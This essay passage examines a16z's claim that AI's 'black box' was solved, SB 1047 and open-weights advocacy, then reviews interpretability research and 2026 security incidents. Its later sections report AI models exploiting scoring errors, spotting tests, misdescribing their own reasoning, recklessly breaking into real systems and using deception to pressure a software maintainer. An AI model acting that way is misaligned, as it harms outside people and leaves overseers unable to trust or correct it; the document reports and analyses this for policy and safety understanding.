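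On 27 March 2024, before the concessions, a16z sent the NTIA its comment on models with openly available weights, for a study that Biden's executive order had requested. In a letter that summer, the firm cited this comment to support its view that open models lower barriers to entry, promote innovation and competition, and reduce bias. It did not cite the comment to support any claim about the black box. Most of these benefits don't require anybody to understand a model's reasoning. For example, a start-up can save money by building on Llama without knowing how it works.

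The letter was part of the dispute over SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August, and its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, signed the letter. By then the firm held stakes in nearly 100 companies developing AI.

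In this letter, the firm wrote that open models let governments, regulators and the public "evaluate them in a more transparent manner", and it did not repeat the black-box claim. The comparison with closed models is true in that outsiders can study an open model's internals. It is a much weaker claim than the one a16z had made to the Senate, and the firm could have made it in 2023.

Elsewhere in the letter, a16z complained that there were no standard measures of AI safety, which would make audits hard for both auditors and companies. It also objected that executives would have to swear, under penalty of perjury, to the risks and possible size of the harm their models might cause, and called this "an untenable challenge". The firm reasonably blamed the bill's vague wording, but the task would be much easier if engineers could look inside a model and see why it behaves as it does. In 2023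 a16z had argued against regulation partly by claiming that engineers could do this.

a16z's complaint about the shutdown rule is also hard to reconcile with Andreessen's description of AI as "controlled by people". The firm thought the bill unfairly made developers responsible for shutting down models "whether in the control of the developer or not". Wiener denied that the bill required this for modified versions no longer in a developer's possession. Whichever reading was correct, a16z assumed that a company may lose control of a model it has made.

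Hashim and Lovely accused Andreessen Horowitz of running its campaign on "misleading claims and outright lies", and treated the black-box sentence as an earlier example. They also cited the firm's statement that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for dangerous purposes. The bill required only "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than certainty. They are right about this example, and the firm quoted that definition in its own letter to Wiener.

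The firm had a better defense of its claim that the bill would in some cases make start-up founders criminally liable, which Wiener had called misleading. Ramaswamy replied that it was fair to point out that the certificates carried a penalty for perjury. He was correct about the text, but Hashim and Lovely object that the firm left out the most important condition, which was that only people who deliberately lied to the government would have committed a crime. Neither a16z nor Casado responded to their request for comment.

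The black-box claim was a lie only if the people who made it knew in 2023 that it was false. Casado's concession that it was false does not show that he knew this at the time, and carelessness would explain the claim about as well as dishonesty. Carelessness less easily explains why he still had the claim pinned to the top of his Twitter page when Hashim and Lovely published their article, after he had already said it was wrong.

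Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In December, Brice reported in *Fortune* that Casado hoped to leave the debate to others (*A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*, 2024).

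## 2025 and 2026: the firm's later case and the evidence on understanding and control

After 2024, neither a16z nor its partners are known to have repeated the claim that the black box problem is solved. They continued to describe AI as ordinary computing, and they argued for open models on grounds that don't depend on anyone understanding how the models work. Matt Perault, a former member of Facebook's policy team who became the firm's head of AI policy, did much of this work.

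### Rules for use, not for development

Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, pointed out that no single law covers how companies build computers, but that anyone who uses one to commit a crime is liable. He wanted lawmakers to treat AI the same way. Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal officer, gave an example on the firm's podcast AI + a16z, in *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (2026). He said that using malware to break into somebody's computer is a crime in the United States, but that writing it is not in itself a crime, because people who test security need the same techniques.

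Lawmakers could accept this argument whether or not anyone understands neural networks, so the firm no longer needed the black-box claim. In *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz told Perault that "we do not really know how these things work", and Perault did not dispute it. Perault's reason for leaving developers alone was that AI development "is just science. It's math."

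Labenz objected that a fine can't undo some harms, such as the escape of a dangerous virus created in a laboratory. Perault answered that society allows risky biological research because it also produces cures, and that it punishes the release of a virus instead. He also doubted that making companies publish safety plans would prevent many accidents. Labenz partly agreed, but said the plans were meant to avoid "flying blind" about what companies have in their laboratories. Perault thought many disclosure rules would violate the First Amendment. He proposed a short fact sheet for each model, with details such as the date its training data ends. Customers might find that useful, but a regulator would learn nothing from it about unreleased models.

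Perault also argued that a16z has its own reasons to want safe products. Its funds run for ten years, so it would lose money if AI boomed and then collapsed after a string of scandals. This argument is believable for harms that drive customers away, but the same incentive gives the firm much less reason to pay for protection against a rare disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

Horowitz made the argument from mathematics most bluntly in The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026). He recalled telling a White House official under Biden, "At the core, AI is math," and that regulating models would therefore mean "regulating math". By his account, the official replied that the government had done this in the 1940s with nuclear physics. The reply shocked Horowitz, but it was fair, because ransomware is mathematics in the same sense and Ramaswamy wants the law to punish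 people who use ransomware.

### Casado's new argument

In January 2026 Casado returned to the debate, which he had hoped to leave to others. On the firm's podcast he argued that lawmakers can't write sensible rules for AI development until they know AI's "marginal risk", the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. He cited Dawn Song, a security researcher at Berkeley, who says this is still an open research question.

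Casado had told the Senate in 2023 that open models were trustworthy because the industry had solved the relevant scientific problem. Now he wanted lawmakers to wait because the science was unsettled. The second argument is better, since a rule aimed at a risk nobody can describe may well miss it. But in the same conversation he said of AI models that "these are just computer systems", which suggests that AI adds little to the old risks, and he can't know that if the size of the added risk is unknown.

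Casado said he would discuss rules for development if someone developed a system that "you couldn't contain" and showed that it carried a risk today's computers don't. He said nobody had shown this "at all". His condition is easier to test than Andreessen's examples from 2023, which included an AI that hires a hitman.

### Open models on other grounds

Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, based their case on price, competition and rivalry with China. They cited research estimating that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by over 70% and saved consumers $25 billion. They also wrote that 80% of developers who build with open source tools use Chinese ones. They repeated the line about eyeballs and bugs, crediting it to Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, rather than to Raymond. This time they applied it to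 software, where it works best, and did not claim that people could find a model's flaws by reading its weights.

Casado's remarks about China are hard to reconcile with his earlier claim. He called it dangerous for American start-ups to depend on Chinese open models, mainly because a Chinese company could withhold its best model for six months. He set aside any "scariness about backdoors", but backdoors would not be scary if engineers could rule them out by reading a model's weights.

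The Trump administration sided with the firm on openness but did not accept that the black box was solved. Ramaswamy and Perault welcomed the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which has a section on encouraging open models. Another section describes the inner workings of the most advanced systems as "poorly understood" and calls for research on interpretability. In *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), its submission on federal science policy, a16z asked for a public cluster of about 10,000 advanced processors for researchers and start-ups. Academics could use such a cluster to study what goes on inside models, though the firm did not mention this.

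On 24 July 2026 a16z signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The State of AI, a newsletter, counted 25 initial signatories, not including OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and pointed out that many had money at stake. Nvidia, for instance, sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models. The later list has more than 200 names, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

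The signatories argue that when models have open weights, many researchers can "examine their behavior, identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards". The evidence supports this claim, because people can test a model's behaviour without following its reasoning. The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, much as a16z had assumed in its letter to Wiener.

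Andreessen gave two interviews in June 2026. In the first, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (2026), he told Michael Malice that many fears about technology come from misunderstanding how innovation creates opportunity. In the second, *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), he blamed regulation, policy choices and poor infrastructure for many of the obstacles to AI's benefits.

### How much researchers can explain

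In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and that they are right to be. He estimated that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so the features found in Claude 3 Sonnet would be at most about 3% of them. He was still optimistic, largely because of a newer method that traces how features act on one another.

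Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe the results of this method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained about 30 million features to imitate part of the computation in every layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. For a single prompt, they then drew an "attribution graph", a diagram with an arrow from each active feature to the later ones it affects. The strength of an arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* is

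*A* (*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ × *w* (*s* → *t*)

where *a*ₛ is how active the first feature is and *w* is the strength of the connection between the two on that prompt. The arrows into a feature add up to the input that decides how active it becomes, apart from a remainder that the features fail to reproduce.

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which led to the answer Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it answered Sacramento. This was about as close as anyone had come to reading what a16z in 2023 had called "the logic behind their conclusions".

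The researchers also looked at how the model added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying the one, so a user who relied on that explanation would have been wrong about how it did the sum.

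Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they thought they had captured only a small part of what the model did. Their graphs also don't explain an important step, called attention, in which the model selects which earlier words to draw on. The method takes those selections as given, so if a mistake comes from drawing on the wrong word, the graph may not show why.

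Google DeepMind had less success with sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, tried to detect harmful intentions in users' requests from a model's internal activity. They compared autoencoder features with a much simpler tool called a linear probe, which calculates

*p* = *σ*(**w** · **x** + *b*)

Here **x** is the model's activity, **w** and *b* are numbers learned from labelled examples, and *σ* turns the result into a probability. The probe worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of request missing from its training examples. Detectors built from a few autoencoder features did clearly worse on these new kinds of request, and the team moved most of its effort to other work.

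Probes are useful, but they don't explain anything. Training one requires knowing what to look for and having examples of it, so nobody can train a probe for a flaw they don't know exists. Researchers had hoped autoencoders would help by listing a model's concepts without being told which ones mattered. Sharkey and colleagues had already warned in their January 2025 review that the field's methods needed conceptual and practical improvements before many of the hoped-for benefits could arrive.

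An experiment at Anthropic came closer to what an inspector of an open model would have to do. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. The fourth could only send the model questions, and it failed. This is good evidence for giving outsiders more access. But companies that release open weights usually keep the training data private, and these teams knew from the start that there was something to find.

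Outsiders have also used open weights to correct a model's mistake. Transluce did this by suppressing the parts of Llama associated with dates and Bible verses. Each of these successes concerned one behaviour or a handful of prompts. Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind includes several of the researchers behind the autoencoder study, shares Belrose's objection to the phrase "black box". But when discussing the numbers inside a network, he told the podcaster Robert Wiblin, "We just don't know what any of it means."

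By the end of 2025, Nanda had given up full understanding as his team's goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that the team would now choose problems connected to safety and check its methods on current models. He drew on Anthropic's work with a Claude Sonnet model that could often detect when it was being tested. Such a model may behave worse outside tests. Researchers can reduce this effect by finding a pattern in the model's activity that distinguishes text about being tested from other text, then subtracting some of that pattern while the model runs, much as Anthropic had turned features up and down in Claude 3 Sonnet. Nanda noted that this simple method had worked better than more complex ones. Researchers can use it without understanding most of the model.

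Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He would "bet strongly" on a sophisticated and reliable way of diagnosing even very advanced models within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic hopes to sell explanations to industries that need them, and if this commercial interest affects Amodei's forecast, it probably makes it too hopeful. a16z told governments that the problem was solved more than three years before even the 2027 date.

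### Tests that reached real systems

If nobody can fully explain a model, people might still control it by testing it and limiting what it can reach. Events in the summer of 2026 tested this idea. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told that everything was simulated, but the tests had been set up wrongly and left connected to the internet.

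In a July incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 interfered with a real software project and used deception to pressure its maintainer. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards against hacking. It reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

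One can reasonably blame people for all of this. They gave the models offensive tasks and left or opened a route to the internet. In Anthropic's four cases, they also supplied false information about the targets, and a human security tester given the same information might also have attacked a real company by mistake. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in those cases. People could still switch the models off and study what had happened.

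Anthropic attributed only part of the behavior to bad setup. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A careful human tester would have stopped to check. Anthropic called the models' behavior misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intended.

The institute's later experiments make the innocent explanation harder to accept. Its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. In 2023 Andreessen had answered fears about language models' aims by pointing to their skill at moral reasoning, but in this experiment that skill did not stop the model from attacking.

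The replays don't show why. The model may have mistaken the warning for another part of an exercise, rather than been indifferent to the victim. Newer Claude models attacked less often, which is encouraging, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer, better at recognising a test, or both. Researchers need to look inside the models to find out which, and subtracting the pattern for "this is a test" is one way to try.

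These incidents do not meet Casado's condition, because people had made the gaps in the barriers and nobody showed that a model could escape from a properly sealed test. But they are evidence against his statement that these are "just computer systems". An ordinary program connected to the internet by mistake does not search for ways into strangers' machines unless somebody programmed it to. Even the Morris worm, which spread much further in 1988 than its author intended, spread because he had programmed it to copy itself. Anthropic's engineers wanted models that were good at security work, but the resulting models also ignored signs that they were attacking real targets.

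Amodei had written in April 2025 that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception by AI "in truly real-world scenarios". The British case took place during a test, but the model tried to deceive a real person. Anthropic later called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The incidents also make it harder for the law to separate use from development, which a16z wants it to do. In Ramaswamy's example, the law catches a criminal who uses malware on purpose. None of these incidents involved a malicious user, and the main American law against hacking mostly covers people who break in intentionally. Perault could answer that whoever runs a test is using the model and should pay for any damage. That seems fair, but a law that made developers liable for careless testing would regulate part of AI development.
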